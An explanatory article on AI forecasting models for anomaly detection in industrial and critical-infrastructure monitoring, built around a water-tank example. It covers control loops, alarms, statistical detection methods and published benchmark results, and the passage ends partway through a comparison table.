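# AI forecasts in industrial monitoring: anomaly detection, autonomous control and safety in critical infrastructure

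## How do sensor readings become control actions in an industrial plant?

Industrial plants continuously measure level, pressure, flow, temperature and voltage, and computers turn those measurements into commands for pumps, valves and breakers. Plants also store the readings, so engineers can train a model on them to forecast what a sensor should show next. When a reading differs a lot from the forecast, the cause may be a leak, a worn pump, a faulty sensor or an intruder. Depending on the plant, the forecast may only trigger a warning on a screen, or it may feed software that runs part of the process without anyone approving each step.

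Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices and data centres. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes building automation and transport systems in OT, along with the control systems of factories and refineries. Much OT runs critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, gas, transport and other systems whose failure endangers public health, safety or essential supply. A bad command in OT can injure people, pollute a river or halt production.

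### A water tank

Suppose a tank holds drinking water for a small town. A pump fills it and the town's demand drains it. One meter measures the inflow, another measures the outflow, and a level sensor measures the depth, which is normally 2.00 m. A separate high-level switch, mounted higher up the wall with its own wiring, cuts power to the pump if the water reaches it. A model forecasts the level one minute ahead. The standard deviation of its forecast error is 0.03 m, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about two in three forecasts are within 0.03 m of the reading.

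The rate at which the tank fills is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the tank's floor covers 10 square metres, the pump delivers 30 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 24. The surplus is 6 cubic metres an hour, or 0.1 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level by 1 cm a minute. If the outlet valve jams shut while the pump keeps running, all 30 cubic metres an hour stay in the tank and the level rises 5 cm a minute.

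### Set points and feedback

A controller keeps the level near a target value called the set point, here 2.00 m. It compares each measurement with the set point and adjusts the pump to reduce the difference, a process called feedback. NIST describes the sensor, controller and actuator as a control loop. An actuator is any device that acts on the process, such as a valve, breaker or motor. This is closed-loop control because the measurement determines the action and no person approves it. Running the pump on a timer regardless of the level would be open-loop control, and having an operator switch it by hand would be manual control.

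The crudest feedback is a pair of trip points: start the pump below 1.90 m, stop it above 2.10 m. A smoother rule varies the flow in proportion to the error. Suppose the controller sets the pump's flow, in cubic metres an hour, to

24 + 100 × (2.00 − level in metres).

At 2.00 m the pump matches a demand of 24. At 1.94 m it delivers 30, so the level rises at 1 cm a minute at first, then more slowly as the gap closes. But if demand rises to 30 and stays there, the level settles at 1.94 m, because this rule delivers 30 only when the level is 6 cm low. Engineers correct this with an integral term, which accumulates past error, and often add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. A controller with all three terms is called a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It doesn't need a computer; *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) lists five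 instrument makers that were selling compressed-air PID controllers by 1950.

Feedback corrects an error without identifying its cause, which makes it very useful for control but also makes faults harder to find. If the tank springs a small leak, the integral term raises the pump's flow until the level is back at 2.00 m, and from then on the level sensor shows nothing unusual. But the inflow meter now reads higher than the outflow meter even though the level is not rising, which is evidence of a leak.

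Control loops can also sit inside one another. An outer loop may read the tank level and calculate how much flow the pump should deliver. That flow becomes the set point for an inner loop, which adjusts the motor's speed to achieve it. Any software with permission to write a set point can therefore control equipment it has no direct connection to.

### The path of one reading

Engineers often use the Purdue model, which has six levels numbered 0 to 5, to describe where devices belong. In *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the training organisation SANS, Mathezer traces the model to Purdue University in the early 1990s, where its creators wanted to set out how industrial control systems and business networks should relate.

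A water depth reading of 1.94 m starts at level 0, where the sensor produces an electrical signal that varies smoothly with the depth and a converter turns the signal into a number. At level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the number, applies its control rule and commands the pump to run faster. This control action involves only the bottom two levels. Loops of this kind repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

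At level 2, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from scattered equipment into a control room, regularly requests the latest values from the PLC. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example intervals. The reading appears on the operator's screen, where the operator can also change the set point. At level 3, a historian, which is a database of time-stamped readings, stores the reading for engineers to study later. Levels 4 and 5 contain the company's business networks, including email and billing, usually separated from the lower levels by firewalls and a buffer network.

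Predictive models can be used at several of these levels. The table below draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight other agencies in December 2025. CISA took its version of the levels from Santander Pelaez's *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (2023).

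| Purdue level | Typical devices | In the tank example | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Level sensor, flow meters, pump | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The controller that sets the pump's flow | Small pretrained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state |
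| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | The operator's display and alarms | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | The archive of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | The water company's billing | Language models and AI agents for business workflow; analysis of exported plant data |

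Forecasting models therefore belong mostly to levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work in the business layers, using data that the plant has sent out. CISA describes the entries as a mix of established and potential uses, so the table shows where models can be used but not how many plants use them there. NIST began revising its OT guide in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence, machine learning and behavioural anomaly detection.

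A model's position in the control system affects how quickly it can detect a fault. If the tank's outlet jams and the level rises 5 cm a minute, a model in the PLC can detect the change within seconds. A model that uses data collected every 60 seconds may not receive a new reading until the level has risen 5 cm, which is already more than its normal forecast error.

Experts disagree about whether the Purdue model still describes real plants. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of IT and OT had made the model obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that it was probably obsolete as a network architecture but defended its layering of functions. The critics are partly right, because a cloud service can now read a plant's archive and send a set point back down, crossing every level on the way. Historians and operator screens also appear at both level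 2 and level 3 in the published tables. The levels are more useful for naming functions than for describing how the network is laid out.

### Alarms and the safety instrumented system

The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) defines an alarm as a signal to an operator that a problem requires attention and a response. Conventional alarms use fixed limits. For the tank, engineers might choose a low alarm at 1.70 m and a high alarm at 2.30 m, with the independent switch at 2.50 m. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The operator has 20 minutes between the high alarm and the switch if the level rises 1 cm a minute, but only four minutes if the outlet is jammed and the level rises faster.

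Fixed limits can miss abnormal readings that fall within the allowed range. A reading of 2.12 m sets off no alarm, even if the model had forecast 2.00 m and the gap was four times the standard deviation of its error. Tightening the limits creates more alarms, and operators can only handle so many. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. *Alarm handling*, an industry briefing note, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity and one of them went off 921 times in a week. According to the same note, operators facing as few as 10 alarms a minute in an emergency will soon abandon the alarm list. Warnings from a forecasting model add to these operators' workload.

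The high-level switch works without the operator. It is a very small safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a preset limit. Engineers grade the required reliability of such a function by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The switch is useful largely because it is independent of the ordinary controls. If the level sensor sticks at 1.94 m, the controller keeps pumping and the operator's screen looks fine, but the water still reaches the switch. NIST notes that plants historically kept these systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control, and that some modern products let the two exchange data or combine them in one device. Such products must still meet the same safety standard, IEC 61511.

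Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, whether an alarm counts as part of a safety system depends on how much the site relies on it to prevent a major accident, not just on its hardware. If the site claims that the alarm and the operator's response cut the risk by a factor of more than 10, HSE classes the alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system. A warning from a forecasting model would presumably face the same test if a site relied on it that heavily.

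### Safety and security

In OT, CISA uses "safety" only for functional safety, which concerns physical harm to people or property and depends on equipment working correctly. Security means protecting information and systems against tampering, disclosure and loss of service. The tank's high-level switch can rust in place and create a safety problem without any intruder, while someone who reads the historian without authority breaches security without endangering anyone. An unauthorised change to the set point or the alarm limits breaches security and may also lead to a safety failure.

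Security and safety can conflict. Locking a screen after several wrong passwords is good security, but it is dangerous if it locks out an operator who is trying to stop a pump. According to NIST, operational technology (OT) usually puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety as the overriding concern.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

An AI system can advise an operator, change set points within limits, or act on equipment directly. An advisory model for the tank might display a forecast that the level will reach 2.30 m in half an hour, and the operator decides whether to slow the pump. A model that changes set points might lower the target from 2.00 m to 1.85 m while electricity is expensive, within a range of 1.80 to 2.20 m engineers have fixed. The conventional controller still runs the pump. A model that acts directly sends speed and stop commands to the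 pump, with no conventional controller in between.

Computers were advising operators, adjusting set points and controlling valves directly decades before plants used neural networks. Bennett describes early systems that calculated plant settings and either advised operators or adjusted the set points themselves. At Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a computer that went on line in March 1959 took in 103 measurements and had 14 control outputs. Five outputs worked the reactor's feed valves directly, and the other nine changed the set points of analogue controllers. In November 1962, the British firm ICI started up a soda ash plant at Fleetwood in Lancashire whose computer ran 98 control loops. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* describes this step as removing the analogue "middlemen".

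Plants that let a computer adjust their controls did not always keep using it that way. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a former engineer's memoir, describes control-room knobs turning by themselves as an IBM 1800 computer changed the set points at a mill. Some of its optimising routines succeeded, but staff often ran the processes by hand, and the computer ended up doing little more than collecting data. This is one person's memory of one company, but it suggests that a system's official role and its daily use may differ.

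The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sorts AI systems into four levels by who makes the decision. At the "insight" and "collaboration" levels, a person decides with the machine's help. At the "operation" level, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the "fully autonomous" level it needs no human oversight. Models that only advise operators fall in the first two levels. Models that change set-points automatically and models that act directly on equipment both fall in the last two, so the scale does not separate a model that adjusts a target within a fixed range from one that drives the pump. That difference matters a good deal to a plant engineer, because the set-point model still has a conventional controller and a hard limit beneath it.

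The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. The tank's high-level switch is automatic because engineers specified its trigger and action in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does, so its behaviour is harder to list beforehand.

Less human involvement generally means less time to catch a mistake. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), treats the amount of autonomy and the significance of a failure as separate questions. Even an AI system that only gives advice can have physical consequences. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system reviews maintenance data from a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies maintenance that the operator could drop. With less upkeep, the turbine may shut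 down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown may be followed by a reactor shutdown, so the reactor's protection systems would have to work more often than they should.

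## How does a forecasting model detect an anomaly?

A forecasting model usually detects an anomaly with the same short calculation, whether it only advises an operator or runs a pump itself. The software forecasts the next sensor readings from recent ones, then subtracts each forecast from the actual reading. It combines the differences into one score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Engineers choose how to do each step, and the choices after the forecast can matter as much as the forecast itself.

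### From readings to residuals

The stretch of recent readings is called the context window. A short window keeps the model small and quick but leaves out slow patterns. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) used only five readings, 10 seconds apart. *ISTGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fits the window to the plant's cycle. It compares a signal with delayed copies of itself, takes the delay with the best match as the length of the cycle, and makes the window at least that long. A town's demand for water probably repeats daily, so by this rule the tank would need a window of at least 24 hours, or 1,440 one-minute readings.

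The model then forecasts the next value, or several. The residual is the difference between what the model forecast and what the sensor reported:

r = reading − forecast.

The absolute error, |r|, is the size of the forecast error without its sign. A tank reading of 2.12 m against a forecast of 2.00 m has an absolute error of 0.12 m, or four standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, one at least this large occurs about once in 16,000 readings, or about once in 11 days for a tank with one reading a minute.

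### One score from many sensors

A real plant has dozens or hundreds of signals. The simplest way to combine them is to add up the absolute errors of all C channels, as Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, do after putting every channel on the same scale:

E = |r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_C|.

Summing the forecast errors from all sensors can hide a fault in one of them. The test data come from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant in Singapore with 51 recorded signals. If each signal's error follows a bell curve and is measured in its own standard deviations, the sum of the 51 absolute errors averages about 41 and normally varies by about 4. One sensor that is four standard deviations off raises the sum by only about 3, which is less than its ordinary variation.

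Deng and Hooi use the largest sensor error instead of the sum, because an anomaly may affect only one sensor. They first rescale each sensor's errors by subtracting their median and dividing by their interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. But with more sensors, a large error is more likely to occur by chance. With a threshold of three standard deviations, one sensor gives a false alarm in 0.27% of readings, while the largest of 51 independent errors exceeds the threshold about 13% of the time.

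Neither method uses the fact that errors on different sensors often go together. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out a standard statistic that does:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

Here r is the column of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and how much each pair varies together. If the errors are independent, z is the sum of the squares of the residuals, each measured in standard deviations. If they also follow bell curves, z has a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of sensors. The table *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* gives a threshold of 12.84 for three sensors and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The 2.12 m reading crosses it alone, since 4² is 16. Three independent sensors that are each 2.1 standard deviations off also cross it, at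 13.2, though none would look alarming separately.

The covariance makes the biggest difference when two sensors normally agree. Suppose two sensors measure the level in the same tank and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because an unexpected surge in demand moves both. If both read two standard deviations high, z is 4.4. If one reads two high and the other two low, z is 40, above the two-sensor threshold of 10.60. The sum of absolute errors is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

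### Setting the threshold

Even a false alarm rate of 0.5% produces about seven false alarms a day if the detector calculates a score every minute. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on training data. This is a reasonable way to compare models without looking at the test labels, but in a control room it would produce about 72 false alarms a day at one score a minute. Deng and Hooi use the highest score from a separate stretch of normal data, which gives fewer alarms but means that one unusual moment in that stretch can set the threshold too high.

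The chi-squared threshold also depends on the residuals following a bell curve, and real residuals often don't. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by building thresholds from past forecast errors.

### Small errors that persist

A test on single readings can easily miss an error that is small but never goes away. The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over time:

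Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ − k).

Here uₜ is the latest residual, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, then resets S to zero. Bourazas (2026) states in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the size of the shift engineers want to catch.

Suppose the tank's residuals are suddenly 0.03 m too high on average, a shift of one standard deviation. With k at 0.5, S climbs by about 0.5 a minute and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly 10 minutes. A test for single residuals beyond three standard deviations would take 44 minutes on average to detect the shift. When they check for shifts in either direction, both tests give a false alarm about once in 400 readings, so the cumulative sum is faster without causing more false alarms.

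Murguia and Ruths use z in the sum instead of a single residual, so the sum covers all the sensors. In a healthy plant, the average of z equals the number of sensors, so the allowance has to be larger than that number. Otherwise the sum climbs to the threshold even when nothing is wrong.

### A sensor fault of 1 mm a minute

Some faults are too slow for any test on one-minute forecasts. Suppose the level sensor starts to read too high, and its error grows by 1 mm every minute. The controller acts on the false reading and slows the pump from 24 to 23.4 cubic metres an hour. The water level then falls by 1 mm a minute while the reading stays close to 2.00 m. Each forecast starts from the latest reading, which already contains the fault, so at most 1 mm of it, a thirtieth of a standard deviation, appears in any one residual. Even a running total of the residuals would need about 8,100 minutes,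 more than five days, to rise three standard deviations above the noise.

The flow meters reveal the fault much sooner. Starting from a level that engineers have checked, the software adds the water that has entered, subtracts the water that has left and divides by the floor area of 10 square metres:

level = starting level + (water in − water out) / 10.

| Minutes since the fault began | Sensor reading | Level from the flow balance | Gap, in standard deviations |
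|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 0 |
| 30 | 2.00 m | 1.97 m | 1 |
| 60 | 2.00 m | 1.94 m | 2 |
| 90 | 2.00 m | 1.91 m | 3 |

The balance works because it doesn't restart from the latest reading, so the gap keeps growing. The 90 minutes assume that the balance is as accurate as the one-minute forecast, which is optimistic. If the outflow meter reads 1% high, the balance drifts by 0.4 mm a minute, or 36 mm over 90 minutes. Engineers would have to restart it periodically from a checked level, which limits how slow a fault it can catch. Without the balance, the water would reach the low alarm limit of 1.70 m after five hours, and the alarm would not sound because it uses the same sensor.

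### Regression

The oldest forecasters are linear. An autoregressive model predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of the last p readings plus a constant, and ordinary least squares finds the weights with a single formula:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Each row of X holds one past window, and the matching row of Y holds the reading that followed it. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that this method had the best average rank against 21 other detectors, many of them deep neural networks, on six collections of single-signal data.

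They also explain why linear regression does so well. If a signal is a stationary Gaussian process, meaning that its values jointly follow bell curves and its statistical behaviour doesn't change with time, the best forecast from a fixed window is always a weighted sum of the readings in that window, which is what linear regression computes. A larger squared residual then means a less probable reading. Signals from a plant that starts and stops its pumps aren't stationary, so the argument covers only part of what happens there. In the same tests, linear regression was best at detecting isolated odd values, while a neural network called KAN-AD was better at detecting distorted shapes and changed trends, where the evidence is spread over many readings.

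### Recurrent networks and NASA's telemetry

A recurrent network processes the window one reading at a time and carries an internal memory forward. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds learned gates that control what the memory keeps and drops. The best-known use of LSTMs for anomaly detection comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the Curiosity rover on Mars and from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture.

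The team trained a separate LSTM for each telemetry channel, so that engineers could trace an alarm to one signal. Each network received the last 250 time steps of its channel, along with coded information about commands sent to the spacecraft, since a command can explain a sudden jump. The networks forecast one step ahead with an average error of 5.9%. Normal jumps still caused brief spikes in the error, so the team smoothed the errors with an average that gave more weight to recent ones.

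The threshold was the more original part. The software tries a range of candidates, each equal to the mean of the recent smoothed errors plus some multiple of their standard deviation. For each candidate it removes the errors above the threshold and measures how far the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest fall. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (flagged points + flagged episodes²).

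A good threshold picks out a few errors that are much larger than the rest. A pruning step then ranks the flagged episodes by their peak error and reclassifies the lowest ones as normal unless the next peak down is at least 13% lower.

The team tested the method on 105 anomalies from the two missions' incident reports. It caught 80% of them, and 87.5% of its alarms were correct. Without pruning, it caught 84.8%, but only 48.9% of its alarms were correct. The forecasts were identical in both runs, so the difference came entirely from how the software handled the residuals. A statistical test also rejected a bell curve for every set of smoothed errors, and thresholds based on one did worse.

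These figures overstate how well the method works, because the test used only about five days of data around each known anomaly. Hundman and colleagues acknowledge that precision was lower in practice. In a pilot that began in October 2017, the system monitored more than 700 SMAP channels and found several confirmed anomalies. However, false alarms were a major obstacle to wider use, since even a couple could discourage busy engineers from using the system.

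No single method has replaced this one. Researchers have moved on to graph networks, transformers and large pretrained models. An LSTM forecaster ranked behind plain linear regression in the comparison by Yugay and colleagues. The method's handling of residuals remains more useful than its network, and Deng and Hooi smooth their scores for the same reason.

### Graph networks

A model with a separate network for each channel can't learn that a valve and a flow meter should move together, a limitation Hundman and colleagues acknowledged. Deng and Hooi's Graph Deviation Network learns such relations from the data. It gives each sensor a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts it during training so that sensors that behave similarly end up with similar embeddings. It then links each sensor to its neighbours, the sensors with the closest embeddings (15 for SWaT). The network forecasts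 each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of that sensor and its neighbours, using learned weights for each neighbour.

In one of their cases, a flow sensor in a water distribution test plant gave false readings that stayed within its normal range, so a fixed limit would have missed them. The network had learned that the flow rises when a certain valve opens. When the false reading rose, the network forecast a change in the valve's status that did not happen, and this triggered an alarm. The alarm pointed to the valve, which was working properly, so an operator would have had to check neighbouring components to find the faulty sensor.

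Links learned only from data can also be coincidences. Zhang and colleagues have a large language model draft the graph from technical documents, plant diagrams and operating data, then check and revise it. Their graph network uses the revised graph to detect anomalies.

### Pretrained foundation models

The models described so far all need training data from the plant they monitor. A time-series foundation model, such as TimesFM, Chronos or MOMENT, is a large forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series. Engineers can use it zero-shot, meaning without training it on the plant's data, which is attractive for a new site or one that often changes its products.

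More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better anomaly detection. In Wen and Chen's tests on electricity meters, TimesFM had the lowest forecast error. But every model, pretrained or not, did poorly at detecting artificial faults in which a meter stuck at one value or responded late. The readings in such faults are individually plausible, so the residuals stay small.

Size also matters if the detector has to run near the equipment. Wen and Chen found that MOMENT took up about 138 megabytes, while a compact neural network they trained on simulated engine data took up 14 kilobytes. MOMENT processed a window in about 13 milliseconds and the compact network in 0.3. Both are fast enough for a tank with one reading a minute, but only the compact network would plausibly fit in a controller with little memory.

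### Reconstruction instead of forecasting

Some detectors use reconstruction instead of forecasting. They compress the current readings into a few numbers, rebuild the readings from those numbers and flag a possible anomaly if the match is poor. The classical version is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which normal data vary most.

The tank illustrates how PCA works. In normal operation, inflow minus outflow equals the floor area times the rate at which the level rises. If engineers plot inflow, outflow and the rate of rise against one another, every normal moment is a point on a flat plane, so two numbers are enough to locate it. PCA learns this plane. A leak breaks the equation and keeps the point off the plane for as long as the leak lasts.

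An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job with curved surfaces. It compresses the readings in a narrow middle layer, then reconstructs them. If the middle layer is too wide, the network can copy almost anything, including faults, so the reconstruction error stays small. A forecasting model can't copy the reading it has to predict, because that reading isn't in its input. It also gives operators an expected value to compare with the real one, which is why Deng and Hooi chose forecasting.

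### Anomalies that enter the context window

A forecaster predicts each reading from earlier ones, so a false reading becomes part of its input at the next step. Suppose the tank's outflow meter suddenly reads 27 cubic metres an hour instead of 24 and stays there. The first forecast is 24, so the residual is large. As more false readings fill the context window, the model soon forecasts 27, and the residual falls to nearly zero even though the meter is still wrong.

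Uray and colleagues saw this when they used TimesFM zero-shot on SWaT. The forecast error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was close to zero, even though they chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. PCA did far better, which they attribute to its fixed model of normal operation, which a long anomaly can't change. They tested one model on one plant, and they note that other researchers have had good results using Chronos to produce features for a separate detector. They suggest using TimesFM to find the moments when a plant's behaviour changes, which it did reliably.

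Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, found a similar problem in pretrained models that reconstruct as well as in those that forecast. Their remedy leaves the model's weights alone and changes its internal description of the data. From a few normal stretches they find the main directions v in which normal descriptions vary. Small trained layers then adjust each new description h along those directions:

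h′ = h + β v (α − vᵀh).

The term vᵀh is the description's current position along v, and α is the position the layers have learned to treat as normal. If β is 1, the adjustment moves the description all the way to α, and if β is smaller, only part of the way. This makes the output look more like normal operation, so an anomaly leaves a larger error.

Another remedy is to give the detector a separate record of normal operation. Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anlu* that the same readings can be normal in one plant and a fault in another. A tank that misses a nightly refill has a problem if it is normally refilled every night, but not if the operators often skip a night. A window of recent readings may not show which is the case. Lan and colleagues trained their detector on pairs of examples with identical readings, different reference records and opposite labels, so that it could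 fit both labels only by using the record. Its average score on 350 test series rose from 0.542 to 0.607 with the record, and fell to 0.499 when they replaced the record with zeros. The record has to be free of anomalies, but 35 of the 350 records contained labelled ones.

### Faults that feedback hides

The other weakness is that the plant's own controller works to remove the deviations a detector looks for. If the tank leaks 1 cubic metre an hour, the controller makes up the loss by raising the pump's flow from 24 to 25, and a model that forecasts the level only from past levels will have a residual near zero.

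*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software (2013)* describes this effect for a helicopter under automatic control. Feedback weakens a fault's visible effect, which makes the fault harder but not impossible to detect. The detectors there received the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings, and they found all three test faults. The equivalent for the tank is to monitor the pump's flow as well as the level. The level calculated from the flow balance then rises by 1.7 mm a minute, a rise the level sensor doesn't show, and the gap between the two levels reaches three standard deviations after 54 minutes.

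Control actions can also make a fault easier to detect. According to *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration (2014)*, this happens when a stronger control input increases the fault's effect faster than it increases the detector's margin for uncertainty. For example, a worn pump that delivers 5% less than commanded falls short by 0.5 cubic metres an hour at a commanded flow of 10, and by 1.5 at 30. If the flow meter is accurate to within 1 cubic metre an hour, only the higher flow reveals the wear. If the meter's error is 6% of the flow, neither flow reveals it.

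Even a clear gap in the flow balance doesn't identify the cause. A level sensor whose reading drifts down by 1.7 mm a minute would produce the same figures as the leak, because the controller would again raise the pump to 25 cubic metres an hour and hold the reading at 2.00 m. The tank would then be filling, with no water escaping, and the water would reach the high-level switch at 2.50 m in about five hours. A second level sensor would distinguish the two cases, since it would agree with the first if the tank were leaking and show a rising level if the first sensor were at fault.

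## How well do these detectors work on industrial data?

Plants rarely publish their sensor data, so most of the evidence about these detectors comes from a few public recordings. In each one, someone has marked when the equipment behaved abnormally. Researchers run a detector over the recording and compare its alarms with the marks. The choice of recording and the way researchers count a success sometimes affect the score more than the detector does.

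### The SWaT recording

The most common recording comes from SWaT, the small treatment plant in Singapore. According to *PhaseNet++* (2026), the plant is a six-stage research testbed at the iTrust cybersecurity centre, with chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. The recording has 51 channels and covers seven days of normal operation, followed by four days in which the plant was attacked at intervals. Researchers usually train detectors on the normal days and test them on the other four, where about 12% of the readings are labelled as attacks.

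*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a version of the dataset in which one attack accounts for about ten of the roughly 15 hours labelled as attacks. A detector can therefore find about 65% of the attack time by catching that one attack.

### Three ways to score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged readings that really are anomalous. Recall is the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

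F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a detector ranks ten readings from the water tank by anomaly score, and the two that come from a leak rank first and third. If the threshold flags the top three, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. If it flags only the first, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 falls to 0.67.

The other two scores don't depend on a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous reading scores higher than a random normal one. The first leak reading outranks all eight normal readings and the second outranks seven, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Random guessing gives 0.5.

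AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly equal to "average precision", the mean of the precision at each anomalous reading in the ranking. In this example, it is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. Guessing would score about 0.2, the share of readings that are anomalous.

When anomalies are rare, AUROC can be high even if the detector is nearly useless. Suppose a tank has 1,000 normal readings and two leak readings, and the detector ranks ten normal readings as more anomalous than both leak readings. AUROC is 0.99, but AUPRC is only 0.13, because an operator working down the list would check ten false alarms before reaching the first leak reading.

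F1 scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. On SWaT, a detector that flags every reading has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.12, so its F1 is 0.22. A detector that flags the whole ten-hour attack and nothing else scores 0.79. Many published detectors score close to 0.79.

### TimesFM and Chronos on SWaT

Uray and colleagues tested TimesFM on SWaT in two ways, both zero-shot. In the first, the model received 100 readings from a channel and forecast the next 32. The errors spiked only at the edges of an anomaly, and F1 was close to zero. Because the threshold was tuned on the test data, F1 should have reached at least 0.22, the score for flagging everything. They may not have tried thresholds that low, so the pattern of the errors is better evidence of the failure than the score.

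The second method applied an isolation forest to TimesFM's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each window inside the model. An isolation forest is a standard outlier detector that splits the data at random and treats points that separate from the rest after few splits as anomalies. The method scored 0.480, against 0.833 for PCA. Even the overall magnitude of the 51 readings, with no model, scored 0.782.

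Uray and colleagues took those baseline scores from Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Position* scaled the channels differently, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is probably too large for scaling to explain. The experiment covered only one plant and one outlier detector, and it used an old version of the model, TimesFM 1.2.0, without fine-tuning. It therefore provides little evidence of what newer or fine-tuned models could do.

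Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *ChronosAD* with a different pretrained model, Chronos. They also used embeddings, but trained another neural network to classify them. Their method reached an AUROC and an average precision of 0.988 on SWaT. Uray and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the pretrained model, the benchmarks or the detector that uses the embeddings.

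The labels are probably a bigger reason. Khan and colleagues trained their network on examples of anomalies, whereas the isolation forest learned only from normal operation. They also scored whole windows, counting a window as anomalous if any reading in it was. The methods they compared it with had no labels, and the best of them, KalmanAE, still reached 0.973 and 0.986 on SWaT. Few plants have recorded enough faults to train a detector on labelled anomalies, though Khan and colleagues argue that digital twins, detailed simulations of a plant, could supply the examples.

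It is also unclear how much Chronos contributed. Removing it cut the average AUROC over 11 data sets from 0.97 to 0.79, but nearly half of that drop came from one data set of hand gestures, where AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.08. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked normal data as more anomalous than the actual anomalies, which looks more like a training failure than a loss of useful information. On heart recordings, removing Chronos made almost no difference.

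### Jet engines, pump sounds and building meters

Wen and Chen compared pretrained models with smaller ones on three other kinds of data, from jet engines, pumps and electricity meters. The engine data come from a NASA simulation of 100 engines that run until they fail. The pump data are sound recordings with factory noise, and the meter data are hourly readings from 12 buildings.

| Data | Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
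|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines | Small trained autoencoder | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| | Isolation forest | 0.952 | 0.887 |
| | MOMENT, pretrained | 0.731 | 0.308 |
| Pump sounds | One-class support vector machine | 0.694 | 0.728 |
| | MOMENT, pretrained | 0.550 | 0.589 |
| Building meters, artificial faults | TimesFM 2.5, pretrained | 0.724 | 0.158 |
| | Chronos, pretrained | 0.722 | 0.146 |
| | LightGBM, trained decision trees | 0.704 | 0.164 |
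| | Ridge regression, trained | 0.685 | 0.155 |

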